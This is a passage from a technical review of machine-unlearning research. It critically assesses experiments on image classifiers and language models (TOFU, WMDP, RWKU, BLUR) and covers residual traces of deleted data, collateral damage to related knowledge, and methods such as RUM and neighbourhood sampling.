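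Kodama and colleagues argue that further training reverses the erasure, because the weights moved almost entirely along the line of the original edit. For task vectors, the share of the movement along that line was usually above 0.95, whereas random movement would give about 0.3 to 0.4 for weight vectors this short. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the measure ignores whether the weights moved forwards or backwards along the line. The variables in a clause also play identical roles, so almost any training would tend to move their weights up or down together.

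### When deletion adds a feature

The concern in all these tests is that something remains that should have been removed. Dolgova and colleagues' construction with a shortcut shows the opposite problem, where the retrained network has a feature that the original never learned.

Each example has a label $y$ of +1 or −1 and three inputs. Two random signs, $z_1$ and $z_2$, determine the label, and a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the examples form the forget set:

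| | Share of the data | Label | Shortcut input | Other two inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain set | $1-\varepsilon$ | $y = z_1z_2$ | $cy$ | $\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,z_1,\ \sqrt{\varepsilon}\,z_2$ |
| Forget set | $\varepsilon$ | $y = -z_1z_2$ | $cy$ | $\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}\,z_1,\ \sqrt{1-\varepsilon}\,z_2$ |

The shortcut input always gives away the label. Neither of the other inputs reveals anything by itself, but whether their signs agree does, a pattern known as XOR. Write $s$ for the shortcut and $\tilde z$ for the other two inputs. The network is

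$$f = a s + \tfrac12 (u\cdot\tilde z)^2 - \tfrac12 (v\cdot\tilde z)^2.$$

The vectors $u$ and $v$ start out equal, so the squared terms cancel. Training can separate them only if the label correlates with the product of the two inputs. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the retain set contributes 0.99 × 0.01 to this correlation and the forget set contributes −0.01 × 0.99. The sum is zero, so $u$ and $v$ never change, and the network learns only the shortcut weight $a$.

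Without the forget set, the average is 0.01 and the vectors begin to separate. Larger vectors have larger gradients, so the product feature's growth compounds, while the shortcut has no such feedback. Given enough training, the product feature dominates however small $\varepsilon$ is.

The training required can be far longer than any real run. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $c = 1$ and a starting length of 1 for $u$ and $v$, the paper's formulas imply that the product feature overtakes the shortcut only once the loss has fallen to around $10^{-203}$. With a shortcut a tenth as large, this happens at a loss of about 0.18, but the deleted inputs are then about eight times as large as the retained ones. So the effect is easiest to get when the deleted examples are obvious outliers.

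#### What random labels and gradient ascent do

As in the linear model, random labels pull the network's output on the forget set towards zero. On those examples, the shortcut and the product feature predict opposite labels. The network can reach zero by learning just enough of the product feature to cancel the shortcut, and then it stops learning. The shortcut ends up $(1-\varepsilon)/2\varepsilon$ times as strong as the product feature, measured by how much each varies across the data. Training on the retain set at the same time makes both features grow, but the random labels still hold the output on the forget set near zero, so the ratio approaches the same value.

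Gradient ascent weakens the shortcut and strengthens the product feature, as retraining would, but it starts very slowly because the original network is highly confident on the forget set, which makes the gradient there tiny. The training time needed to reach a given confidence grows exponentially with that confidence, and ascent needs a similar time to undo it. The ratio of the two times approaches 1 when the starting weights are small or the shortcut is strong. The shortcut weight also keeps falling after ascent reaches the right balance.

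### Missing and extraneous features on CIFAR-100

To look for such changes in real networks, Dolgova and colleagues define a feature as a pattern of high and low values across a fixed set of images. They extract these patterns from the directions in which a network's embeddings vary most, then group similar patterns from independently trained networks. They call a feature missing if the retrained networks have it and no unlearned network has anything like it, and extraneous if only the unlearned networks have it. They used 20 networks for each method because the features vary between runs.

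They fine-tuned ViT-Tiny, a small pretrained vision transformer, on CIFAR-100 and removed one class from each of the dataset's 20 broader categories, a fifth of the data. The retrained networks lost some features that the original networks had and gained others, in similar amounts. None of the eight unlearning methods produced features close to those of the retrained networks on the forget set.

The researchers then froze each network and trained a new last layer to recognise 102 kinds of flower:

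| Method | Accuracy on forgotten classes | Missing features on flower images | Flower accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.0% | 0.000 | 90.29% |
| No unlearning | – | 0.049 | 89.71% |
| Influence unlearning | 100.0% | 0.050 | 89.69% |
| Representation unlearning | 2.8% | 0.079 | 85.61% |
| LTD | 0.0% | 0.099 | 85.49% |
| NegGrad+ | 0.0% | 0.144 | 84.44% |
| SalUn | 0.9% | 0.134 | 80.40% |
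| Fine-tuning | 0.3% | 0.139 | 79.62% |
| AMUN | 2.1% | 0.151 | 78.00% |
| Random labels | 0.4% | 0.160 | 75.46% |

All the methods except influence unlearning look successful when judged by accuracy on the forgotten classes, but their flower accuracy differs by ten points. Networks missing more features generally did worse on flowers. Influence unlearning did best only because it had forgotten nothing, so good transfer to a new task doesn't show that unlearning succeeded.

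These results are weak evidence that the methods failed to learn something new. Before unlearning, the original network was missing very little and recognised flowers almost as well as the retrained one. For flowers, then, most of the features missing after random labelling must have been in the original network, and the method destroyed them as a side effect.

In another test, Dolgova and colleagues trained a new last layer on the retain set plus half of the forget set, then compared accuracy on the whole forget set with the retrained network's. The accuracy gap was generally larger for networks whose features differed more from the retrained network's. Representation unlearning was closest to retraining on ordinary accuracy, but it had the largest feature mismatch on the forget set and one of the largest gaps in this test.

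They also edited the embeddings directly. Copying the missing features from a retrained network recovered most of the lost flower accuracy for SalUn, while adding random ones did not. This shows that the features they identified are useful. Copying them from the original network might have worked just as well, and testing that would show whether any of the benefit came from features that only retraining produces.

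### When unlearning is subtraction

Unlearning can work just by removing features when the retrained network would have all the original's features except those that only the forget set supported. This is probably the case for pure-noise images with random labels, since the network learns nothing from them about the rest of the training data. The same applies to Ding and colleagues' linear model when the forget and retain sets share no features.

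When the forget set resembles the retain set, there may be few features to remove. A network retrained without cats can still separate cats from other classes using features it learned from other animals. Making cats inseparable would damage those features, which the retained classes need.

Subtraction fails when the deleted examples had kept the model from learning a feature. The forget set does this in the shortcut construction. In the experiment by Block and colleagues, the digits in the wrong colours stop the network from relying on colour. In such cases, an unlearning method has to train the model on the retain set long enough for it to learn what a retrained model would have learned.

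Nobody knows how common this is among real deletion requests. Dolgova and colleagues also removed a more natural group from CIFAR-100, sea animals on blue backgrounds and plants on green ones, which made up 4.64% of the training images. The unlearned networks' features again differed from those of the retrained networks. When one digit was removed from SVHN, most methods instead left the network's features close to the original's, so the main failure there was too little change.

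## What makes some text hard for a language model to unlearn?

In the image experiments, each item to remove was a picture with one label. People usually want a language model to forget a fact or a passage, and facts don't correspond one-to-one with training examples. Suppose a model trained on a family history should forget who Reid Perry's father is. Several documents may state the fact in different words, and each may also contain facts that the model should keep, such as the father's job. The fact may even follow from text that stays in the training data, such as a list of Richard Perry's children that includes Reid.

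Much of the evidence comes from three benchmarks. For TOFU, researchers fine-tune a model on 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, then unlearn some of them, so they know exactly which text taught the model each fact. WMDP covers hazardous knowledge and RWKU covers 200 famous people, and models learn about both from web text during pretraining. In these two benchmarks, the forget set stands in for training documents that researchers usually can't inspect.

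### When the forget set doesn't match what the model knows

The forget set may word a fact differently from the training data, and how well a model seems to know a fact depends on the wording. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* fine-tuned the seven-billion-weight Llama 2 on 862 facts about 100 invented people, using one sentence per fact. The model then gave the correct completion an average probability of 0.95 in the sentences it had trained on, but only 0.47 in new sentences stating the same facts. With three training sentences per fact, the figures were 0.92 and 0.68.

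The model may also never have learned the fact. In *What Should LLMs Forget*, Xu and colleagues compared a model's predictions on 50 real facts and 50 invented ones, at the words that give the answer. Entropy, which is higher when the model spreads its probability over more possible words, averaged 1.42 for the real facts and 3.96 for the invented ones. The most probable word had an average probability of 0.68 for the real facts and 0.25 for the invented ones. If the entropy for an item in the forget set is as high as for an invented fact, there is probably nothing to unlearn. Trying to unlearn that item anyway would mostly change whatever else the model uses to predict the text.

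This is a problem even for facts the model does know, because few of the words in an answer express the fact. Xu and colleagues found that only about 9% of tokens did so in the original model's answers to RWKU's forget questions. The rest were ordinary phrasing that also appears in retained text. They also examined 300 questions about Stephen King after unlearning with RULE, a method that rewards or penalises whole answers, and found that the model's predictions had shifted about three times as much at the words expressing the fact as elsewhere. But if those words were as rare here as in RWKU generally, most of the total change still fell on ordinary words.

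### Memory Removal Difficulty

Some researchers try to predict which texts will be hard to unlearn. In *A Neuro-inspired Interpretation of Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2025) draw an analogy to mild brain injuries, which tend to disrupt short-term memories more than long-term ones. They make small random changes to all of a model's weights and measure how much the probability the model assigns to a text changes. If it hardly changes, they expect the text to be hard to unlearn.

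Write $P_t(\theta)$ for the log-probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to token $t$ of the text, and $\delta$ for the random change. Memory Removal Difficulty (MRD) is

$$\text{MRD} = \left|\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\sum_{t}\frac{P_t(\theta)-P_t(\theta+\delta)}{P_t(\theta)}\right|.$$

Despite the name, a low score means the text is hard to unlearn. If the random change lowers a token's probability from 0.90 to 0.88, its log-probability goes from −0.105 to −0.128, a relative change of about 21%. A fall from 0.10 to 0.08 changes the log-probability by only about 10%. The researchers average over 200 random changes.

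The researchers tested the MRD score by unlearning ten samples from TOFU and ten from WMDP, one at a time, with several methods and counting the updates each required. Samples with lower MRD needed more updates, and the hardest samples were largely the same across methods. On TOFU, average MRD was 0.25 for frequent samples and 0.64 for infrequent ones, and 0.31 for simple text and 1.00 for complex text. By this measure, common or simple text is harder to unlearn than rare or complex text.

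There are several reasons to be cautious about these results:

- **Length.** The formula adds up the changes over all tokens without dividing by their number, so long answers tend to score higher. The paper's example of a simple answer is "Her mother was a nurse", while its complex example runs to two long sentences.
- **Initial probability.** Feng and colleagues report that text the model already considers likely has a low MRD. Their own averages show the reverse, with 0.77 for likely text and 0.35 for unlikely text.
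- **The calculation.** In the definition, the average comes before the absolute value, so random rises and falls cancel and what remains reflects the curvature of the log-probability. The published algorithm takes the absolute value first, so nothing cancels, and with changes this small the result probably reflects the slope instead.
- **The finishing line.** A sample counts as forgotten once the model's recall of it falls below the average for all samples at the start. Well-memorised samples have further to fall, so they may need more updates for that reason alone.

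MRD also doesn't isolate overlap with other data. Its calculation uses one text and the model, so other examples influence it only through their past effect on the weights. Feng and colleagues suggest that text with strong links to other samples is harder to unlearn. The result for frequent samples is consistent with that, but those samples may also be shorter and simpler. Testing this properly would require adding or removing the samples linked to a text while keeping the text the same.

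### The circuit-guided score

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, look inside the model for signs that text is hard to unlearn. A language model consists of many components, and each passes its output to later ones. A circuit is the set of connections between components that matter most for a particular prediction. Researchers find it by estimating how much replacing the signal on each connection would change the prediction.

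The method has three steps:

1. Search for a small group of samples whose loss rises sharply when a standard method unlearns them, and another group whose loss stays low. Repeat this five times and keep only the samples that recur.
2. Find the circuit for each group in the original model. These are the "easy" and "hard" reference circuits.
3. Find the circuit for every other sample and compare it with both.

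If $s_E$ and $s_H$ are a sample's similarity to the easy and hard circuits, its circuit-guided unlearning difficulty (CUD) is

$$\text{CUD} = \frac{1-s_E}{(1-s_E)+(1-s_H)}.$$

A sample with similarities of 0.8 and 0.6 scores 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4), or about 0.33, which puts it closer to the easy end of the scale from 0 to 1.

Cheng and colleagues used the score to choose easy and hard forget sets from TOFU, and unlearned them from a version of Llama 3.2 with one billion weights. These are averages over four methods, where forgetting is 100 minus the percentage of wording that the model's answers share with the correct ones:

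| Forget set | Forgetting | Performance on retained data | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU's default | 57.8 | 66.7 | 75.5 |
| Easy | 61.1 | 68.0 | 75.3 |
| Hard | 43.7 | 64.3 | 73.1 |

Forgetting was 14.1 points lower with the hard set, and 18.3 points lower under negative preference optimisation. Easy samples relied more on connections between early layers, and hard ones more on connections in later layers or leading straight to the output. For example, one direct connection from the tenth layer to the output appeared in 36% of the circuits for hard samples and 20% of those for easy ones. The score's correlation with length was only −0.02, whereas no length check is reported for MRD.

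Cheng and colleagues describe the score as independent of the unlearning algorithm, but the reference circuits come from samples that were easy or hard for one algorithm to unlearn. Still, the same samples were hard for other methods. When the researchers used a different method to choose the reference samples, the new scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the old ones.

Another weakness is that forgetting is measured by how much wording the model's output shares with the original answer. One TOFU answer reads "The author Ji-Yeon Park identifies as female". A model that writes "male" instead gets the fact wrong but matches every other word. Some samples may therefore look hard to unlearn because most of the answer repeats the question.

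The retained data affects this score a little more directly than it affects MRD. The search in the first step trains on the retain set while it unlearns, so similar retained examples might keep a sample's loss low. The 2.4-point drop on retained data is also consistent with overlap. Cheng and colleagues interpret it as a sign of entanglement, but they did not measure how similar the hard samples were to the retain set.

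The two scores also disagree. After converting MRD so that higher values mean harder samples, Cheng and colleagues found a correlation of −0.27 between the scores on TOFU, which means that samples with a harder rating on one tend weakly to have an easier rating on the other. The correlation should be clearly positive if both scores measured difficulty well.

### Several facts in one passage

*Learning-Time Encoding* gets closer to isolating overlap because it keeps the facts the same and changes only how the training text presents them. In one version, each text stated a single fact. In another, each text was a passage with all the facts about one person, in sentences such as "Richard Perry, born in 1956 in Maryland, works as an airline pilot". A third version kept the passages but gave each fact its own sentence. The models trained on three paraphrases of every text.

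The researchers then unlearned 100 of the 862 facts, chosen at random, with increasing force. They plotted how much the model still knew of the retained facts against how much it still knew of the forgotten ones, and took the area under the curve. A score of 0.5 means that the model loses both kinds of fact at the same rate, and higher is better. The table shows results for gradient ascent, with a similar test on TOFU's authors in the last column:

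| Training text and forget set | Llama 2, family facts | Gemma 2, family facts | Llama 2, TOFU authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact per text | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Passages, scattered facts forgotten | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Passages, all facts about some people forgotten | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Passages with one fact per sentence, scattered facts forgotten | 0.61 | 0.57 | – |

When the family facts were in mixed passages, gradient ascent did no better than erasing facts indiscriminately. Task vectors scored 0.55 on Llama 2's family facts, slightly better than indiscriminate erasure, but only 0.50 on the facts about authors.

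The proposed explanation is that the model learns facts from the same passage together. Earlier research by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li on biographies found that a person's name can encode all the facts about that person, which would make it hard to change one fact alone. But sharing a sentence seems to matter more than sharing a passage. Unlearning worked much better on passages with one fact per sentence, even though they also covered a single person, so learning a passage's facts together can't be the full explanation.

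Format might also explain some of the gap. The forget set and the test questions consisted of sentences with one fact each. Models trained on such sentences had already seen that format, unlike models trained on mixed passages. Forgetting everything about a person also involved a different set of facts, so the third row is harder to compare with the others.

Separating facts in the text made unlearning more selective, much as gradient masking did by separating topics inside the model. Separating facts this way is not very practical, because nobody knows in advance which facts people will want removed. The paper gives the example of celebrities, some of whom may object to a model retaining information about their families while others don't mind.

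#### Which facts have paraphrases

The same study also explains more about its earlier finding that paraphrases help. Here the models trained on one fact per text, and only the number of paraphrases varied:

| Facts with three wordings in training | Llama 2, family facts | Gemma 2, family facts | Llama 2, TOFU authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Forgotten facts only | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
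| Retained facts only | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| All | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Paraphrasing only the facts to be forgotten made them harder to remove, as expected from the earlier tests in which paraphrases of a deleted text stayed in the training data. Paraphrasing everything appears to help because it makes the retained facts more robust. But wording each fact three ways also triples its number of training examples, so repetition could explain some of this.

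Including more wordings of each fact in the forget set can also help. For models trained on one sentence per family fact, unlearning each fact with three new sentences instead of one raised the score for task vectors on Llama 2 from 0.62 to 0.69. The score for gradient ascent rose only from 0.62 to 0.63, and neither method improved on the data about authors.

### Damage close to the forgotten facts

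Unlearning also harms some retained knowledge more than the rest. RWKU includes questions on subjects closely related to the people the model was meant to forget, and Xu and colleagues report results on these questions for the eight-billion-weight Llama 3. Recall is the percentage of the correct answer's wording that the model produced. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam.

| Method | Recall of forgotten facts | Recall of related facts | MMLU |
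|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 76.9 | 87.6 | 63.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 68.4 | 79.8 | 63.5 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 31.5 | 72.1 | 62.8 |
| RULE, one version | 30.3 | 61.4 | 63.3 |

RULE lowered the model's score on related facts by 26 points but didn't lower its MMLU score. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because multiple-choice questions are easier to get right than open ones, but someone who checked only MMLU would have missed the damage.

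Xu and colleagues then measured how far each retained question's activations were from the forget set's average, adjusting for how widely the forget set's activations vary in each direction. After unlearning, the model's answers had changed most on the questions closest to the forget set. Dolgova and Stich had found the same with images, and their theory for linear models predicts this pattern.

The distances hardly changed during unlearning. On one part of RWKU, the distance changed by less than 2.8% for 95% of retained questions, and the rankings of questions by distance at different stages had a correlation of 0.998. It should therefore be possible to identify vulnerable questions before unlearning, as some methods do to choose which retained examples to train on.

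The result is harder to interpret because Xu and colleagues calculated the distances in a model that had already been trained to refuse questions about the forgotten people. Closeness in that model may partly reflect how likely it is to refuse a question, and a refusal shares almost no wording with the original answer. Calculating the distances in the original model would better test whether the overlap existed before the refusal training.

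### Forgotten and retained subjects in one question

Most benchmarks test forgotten and retained subjects separately, but a user may mention both at once. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) built the BLUR benchmark to test such combined queries. In their example, a user asks whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraines. The question is harmless, but Botox's active ingredient, botulinum toxin, is also a potential biological weapon.

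BLUR's main test is simpler than that example. It joins a question from the forget set to an unrelated one from the retain set, such as one about Harry Potter followed by one about another fantasy series. Hu and colleagues took the original model's answer to the retained question alone, then measured how much of its wording appeared in the unlearned model's answer. The first number in each cell is for the retained question alone, and the second is for the combined question:

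| Method | Harry Potter (Llama 2, 7B) | WMDP (Zephyr, 7B) | RWKU (Llama 3, 8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.31 → 0.14 | 0.23 → 0.06 | 0.25 → 0.09 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 0.30 → 0.15 | 0.19 → 0.06 | 0.19 → 0.05 |
| SCRUB | 0.26 → 0.10 | 0.33 → 0.10 | 0.33 → 0.11 |

Scores fell by at least half in every case, and by more than two-thirds on WMDP. In one example, a model unlearned on WMDP could still give a garbled but recognisable account of Euler's theorem. When a question about cloning a virus came first, its answer no longer included the theorem.

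It is hard to tell how much of this drop unlearning caused, because the results don't include the original model's score on the combined questions. Any model has to divide its answer between two questions, and it may phrase the second part differently. Pairing two retained questions would show how much the format alone lowers the score. The scores were also low on ordinary questions, where the unlearned models shared at most a third of the original wording.

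Another BLUR test avoids the problem of wording. Hu and colleagues took MMLU questions and replaced one wrong option with a term from the forget set. The correct answer stayed the same, so a model that understood the question should have done at least as well as before. Accuracy fell from 61.0% to 49.7% for a model unlearned on WMDP with RMU, but changed by less than one point with gradient ascent, negative preference optimisation and SCRUB. The latter three methods make the model less likely to produce terms from the forget set, so the new option may be easier to reject. RMU scrambles activations, which can disrupt how the model processes the whole question when such a term appears in it.

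### Harmless questions near a removed subject

*RA²* (Ling, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studied the same weakness with better controls. It defines forget-adjacent utility as a model's performance on harmless questions with added context related to the removed subject. The question and its correct answer stay the same, so any drop comes from the context.

In one test, they put a WMDP example in front of an MMLU question and scored only the answer to the MMLU question. In another, they inserted content related to the forget set into the MMLU question itself. RMU-LAT is a version of RMU with extra training against attempts to recover the removed knowledge. The table gives accuracy, averaged over ten runs for the unlearned models:

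| Model | MMLU | MMLU with inserted content | MMLU after a WMDP example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, original | 58.1% | 61.1% | 55.9% |
| Zephyr 7B, RMU | 56.5% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Zephyr 7B, RMU-LAT | 57.5% | 46.7% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3 8B, original | 72.9% | 71.9% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3 8B, RMU | 57.3% | 54.5% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3 8B, RMU-LAT | 58.6% | 54.7% | 46.9% |

The WMDP example lowered the original Zephyr model's score by about two points. After RMU, it lowered the score by 27 points, leaving the model only slightly better than guessing among four options. The ordinary MMLU score had fallen by less than two points, too little to indicate this problem. RMU lowered Qwen3's ordinary score by more than 15 points, so the damage to that model was not confined to prompts near the removed subject.

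The researchers also asked a Zephyr model that had undergone unlearning with RMU which pigment makes plants green. It correctly answered chlorophyll. When they added an opening about a biosafety review to the question, it answered "This is a saaaa".

Any prefix might confuse a model, so Ling and colleagues also compared two short cues placed before the same biology question, one harmless and one that hinted at harmful uses. With the harmful-sounding cue, the original Zephyr model scored 53.1%, the RMU version 50.2% and the RMU-LAT version 42.3%. Both unlearned versions also departed further from the original model's predictions with this cue than with the harmless one. The subject of the added text therefore matters, although a short cue lowered scores far less than a full WMDP example did.

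By the retraining standard, these failures are collateral damage. A model that had never trained on hazardous biology should still know about chlorophyll, whatever came before the question. But the overlap may be different from the kind in the image experiments. An MMLU question about history has little in common with a passage about pathogens, and the model can answer the question correctly when it appears alone. The model fails when the two share a prompt, probably because a language model uses the activations for earlier words when it processes later ones. If unlearning has scrambled the activations for the first part of a prompt, the model has to use them when it answers the rest.

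## Which methods reduce the harm from overlap?

Overlap leaves traces of deleted examples in the model and causes unlearning to damage retained ones. Researchers have tried to reduce these harms by changing the forget set, how unlearning treats the retain set, the model's representations, or the original training. Reducing one harm can make the other worse, because protecting retained examples may also protect the features they share with deleted ones.

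### Splitting the forget set by memorisation

The best unlearning method depends on how strongly the network has memorised the images. A real forget set probably mixes typical and memorised images, so Zhao and colleagues propose a procedure called the Refined-Unlearning Meta-algorithm (RUM):

1. Split the forget set into groups with similar memorisation scores.
2. Choose an unlearning method for each group.
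3. Unlearn the groups one after another, treating each group as part of the retain set until its turn comes.

They tested RUM on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images: the 1,000 least memorised, the 1,000 with scores closest to 0.5, and the 1,000 most memorised. They left the network unchanged for the first group, used fine-tuning for the next and SalUn for the last. To check whether the grouping mattered, they also ran single methods on the whole set at once, on three random groups, and on the three memorisation groups. These are the tug-of-war scores, where 1 means matching the retrained network:

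| Method | All at once | Random groups | Memorisation groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.849 | 0.712 | 0.937 |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty on large weights | 0.794 | 0.716 | 0.900 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.802 | 0.632 | 0.879 |
| SalUn | 0.731 | 0.727 | 0.887 |
| RUM, with a method chosen for each group | – | – | 0.965 |

Random splitting made every method worse, although the difference for SalUn was tiny. This is possibly because methods that train on the retain set also train on the groups not yet unlearned. Splitting by memorisation helped all four methods, so the benefit comes from the grouping and not from working in smaller portions. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-100, where the best result was 0.921, from NegGrad+ on all three groups, compared with 0.861 when it unlearned everything at once.

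Most of the gain on CIFAR-10 came from splitting the images into groups. Using fine-tuning for every group scored 0.937, with a margin of error that overlaps with that of the full procedure. The order of the groups also helped SalUn, which makes the network forget too much of the typical images. When those images came first, the later steps largely reversed the excess forgetting.

The test favoured RUM because the forget set consisted of three clearly different groups, whereas most images in an ordinary forget set are typical. Zhao and colleagues also chose the method for each group using earlier results on the same dataset, which they had judged by comparison with retrained networks. A company using RUM to avoid retraining would have to assume that those choices also work on its own data.

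Memorisation scores take a lot of computation, but a substitute based on the network's confidence takes less and gave similar gains. The unlearning itself can also take more computation, since fine-tuning for three groups requires at least three passes over the retain set. Doing nothing for the typical group avoids some of that extra computation.

RUM sorts images by memorisation rather than entanglement, so it does not deal with overlap directly. One group can mix images that have close neighbours in the retain set with images that have none. Zhao and colleagues leave splitting by entanglement to future work.

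### Deleting similar examples as well

In *Forgetting Similar Samples*, Xu and colleagues enlarge the forget set. They rank the retained images by structural similarity to the target, add the closest three, five, seven or ten to the forget set, and retrain the model without that set. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the reconstructed image resembled the target less as they deleted more neighbours. After they deleted five, it looked very different from the target.

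They had also made five altered copies of each target. In ordinary data nobody knows how many near-copies there are, so the company has to pick a similarity cut-off. A cut-off that is too strict leaves copies in the data, while one that is too loose also removes unrelated images. The similarity measure compares pixels, so it is better at finding altered copies than at matching two photographs of the same cat from different angles.

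On Fashion-MNIST, deleting the five neighbours lowered accuracy by only 0.5% compared with deleting the target alone. But that is an average for a single request, and Xu and colleagues did not measure how this affected the people whose data was supposed to stay. If the neighbours include the only other pictures of hairless cats, the network may stop recognising hairless cats with little change in its average accuracy. The loss would matter more in a medical model, where one patient's request might remove the scans of the few other patients with the same disease.

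The losses also grow with the number of requests. If the owners of 1% of the images ask for deletion, and each image has five neighbours, the company deletes up to 6% of its data. Someone could also abuse the rule by submitting close imitations of a competitor's pictures and then asking the company to delete the imitations, which would remove the competitor's pictures too. Limiting the extra deletions to copies of the requester's own data would avoid most of these problems, but the company would need to know where each example came from.

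For language models, Xu and colleagues leave the retained examples in place. They generate new paraphrases of the target, unlearn them together with the original, and add random noise to the activations so that the forgetting extends to other wordings. In most of their tests, they also penalise changes in the model's predictions on the remaining data. They added this approach to two unlearning methods on each of two small Llama models. The models' scores on the paraphrased questions from the training data then fell to about their level before fine-tuning. Adding noise without the generated paraphrases did not lower the scores that far. General performance, including on a common-sense test, was close to that of the same methods without the additions.

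The paraphrased questions were part of the retain set, so by the retraining standard this drop is probably collateral damage, although Xu and colleagues count it as successful forgetting.

### Choosing weights that neighbours use less

SalUn edits the weights that matter most to the forget set, but retained examples may depend on the same weights. Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, try to avoid those weights. They build on an earlier method, Deletion by Example Localization, which chooses weights using the forget set alone. Their version has four steps:

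1. Score each weight's importance to the forget set by multiplying its value by the gradient of the loss and ignoring the sign. Do the same for the retain set.
2. Subtract the retain score from the forget score, and replace negative results with zero.
3. Rank the neurons by the average of their highest-scoring weights, and select neurons until they contain 30% of the network's weights.
4. Reset the selected weights to random values, then train only those weights on the retain set.

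Suppose one weight has a forget score of 5 and a retain score of 4, and another has scores of 3 and 1. The first weight ranks higher on the forget score alone, but subtracting the retain scores leaves 1 and 2, so the second then ranks higher. The researchers also tried multiplying the forget score by 3, 5 or 7 before subtracting, and dividing the forget score by the retain score.

To measure local damage, they built a retain-similar set. For each of 5,000 forgotten CIFAR-10 images, they found the retained image of the same class with the most similar embedding. Some forgotten images shared a nearest neighbour, so the set had 4,575 images. The table shows how far accuracy was below that of a retrained ResNet-18, in percentage points. The last three rows are the versions that calculated the retain scores from a random 5,000 retained images:

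| Score used to choose weights | Test images | Forgotten images | Retain-similar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget score only | 2.58 | 2.70 | 0.31 |
| Forget score minus retain score | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| 7 × forget score minus retain score | 2.42 | 1.90 | 0.33 |
| Forget score divided by retain score | −1.16 | −3.86 | 0.02 |

Plain subtraction came closest to retraining overall. Division did little harm but left accuracy on the forgotten images 3.86 points too high, probably because a ratio can be large for a weight that hardly matters to either set. Scores of 0.01 and 0.001 give a ratio of 10, which is higher than the ratio for either weight in the example above.

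The evidence on neighbours is weak. A gap of 0.31 points is about 14 images and a gap of 0.04 is about two, and the results include no estimate of the variation between runs. The paper's abstract describes the reduction in damage as consistent, but four of the ten new variants harmed the retain-similar images more than the original method did. The gain on test images is more convincing, because 1.94 points is nearly 200 of 10,000 images.

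The retain-similar set may also be too easy a test. With the original method, accuracy fell less on these images (0.31 points) than on retained images overall (0.49 points). Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the retain-similar images lie in dense regions, where many similar images help the network recover. The method also trains on these images after the reset. Dolgova and Stich showed that training on the retain set can hide damage to performance on new inputs, so similar images from outside the training set would be a better test.

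The comparison with retraining also has a weakness. The retrained network trained for 35 passes over its data, compared with 50 for the original, and its test accuracy was four points lower (85.9% against 89.9%). Some of that gap may come from the shorter training rather than the missing images. The whole procedure took just under three minutes with or without the extra scoring, and retraining took less than five.

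### Practising more on the neighbours

Methods that train on the retain set usually sample it evenly, so a vulnerable example gets no more practice than a safe one. In *What Should LLMs Forget*, Xu and colleagues sample the closest examples more often. They rank the retained examples by how far their activations are from the forget set and give the example at rank $r$ the weight

$$w = 1 + \beta\,\max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{r}{\alpha N}\right),$$

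where $N$ is the size of the retain set, $\alpha$ is the share of it that gets extra practice, and $\beta$ sets how much extra. Suppose there are 1,000 retained examples, $\alpha$ is 0.2 and $\beta$ is 4. The closest example is then about five times as likely to be sampled as a distant one, and the hundredth is three times as likely. From the two-hundredth onwards, there is no extra weight. The ranking takes one pass over the retain set, before unlearning starts.

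This sampling is the last of three changes to RULE, the method that rewards or penalises whole answers. The other two aim to make the edit more precise. One assigns rewards to the words that express the fact, so that less of the change falls on ordinary phrasing. The other flattens the model's predictions at those words, so that the model does not just become confident in a different answer. Xu and colleagues added the changes one at a time and measured Llama 3's recall on RWKU, using two reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO. "Attack" prompts are designed to bring out forgotten facts, and they also count towards the average for forgotten facts.

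| Version | PPO: forgotten facts | PPO: attack | PPO: related facts | GRPO: forgotten facts | GRPO: attack | GRPO: related facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULE | 30.3 | 34.2 | 61.4 | 32.5 | 41.1 | 71.9 |
| + rewards for single words | 27.7 | 39.0 | 63.9 | 25.6 | 36.2 | 70.4 |
| + flatter predictions | 24.0 | 26.8 | 61.6 | 22.1 | 31.5 | 65.3 |
| + neighbourhood sampling | 23.7 | 32.5 | 67.7 | 22.6 | 34.0 | 71.1 |

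Neighbourhood sampling raised recall of related facts by about six points with both algorithms and hardly changed average recall of the forgotten facts. But with GRPO, it mostly repaired damage from the previous step, and the final score was slightly below RULE's. Recall of related facts also remained far below the original model's 87.6.

The attack prompts recovered more of the forgotten facts after the sampling was added, with recall rising from 26.8 to 32.5 under PPO and from 31.5 to 34.0 under GRPO. Training on the neighbours may reinforce whatever they share with the forgotten facts. If so, overlap would explain why reducing damage to the neighbours leaves stronger traces of those facts. The differences might also be due to chance, so the table isn't enough to establish this.

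The method protects only what is in the retain set. For a model trained on much of the web, that set is a small sample of what the model should keep, and the facts that unlearning is most likely to damage may not be in it.

### Pushing less on entangled examples

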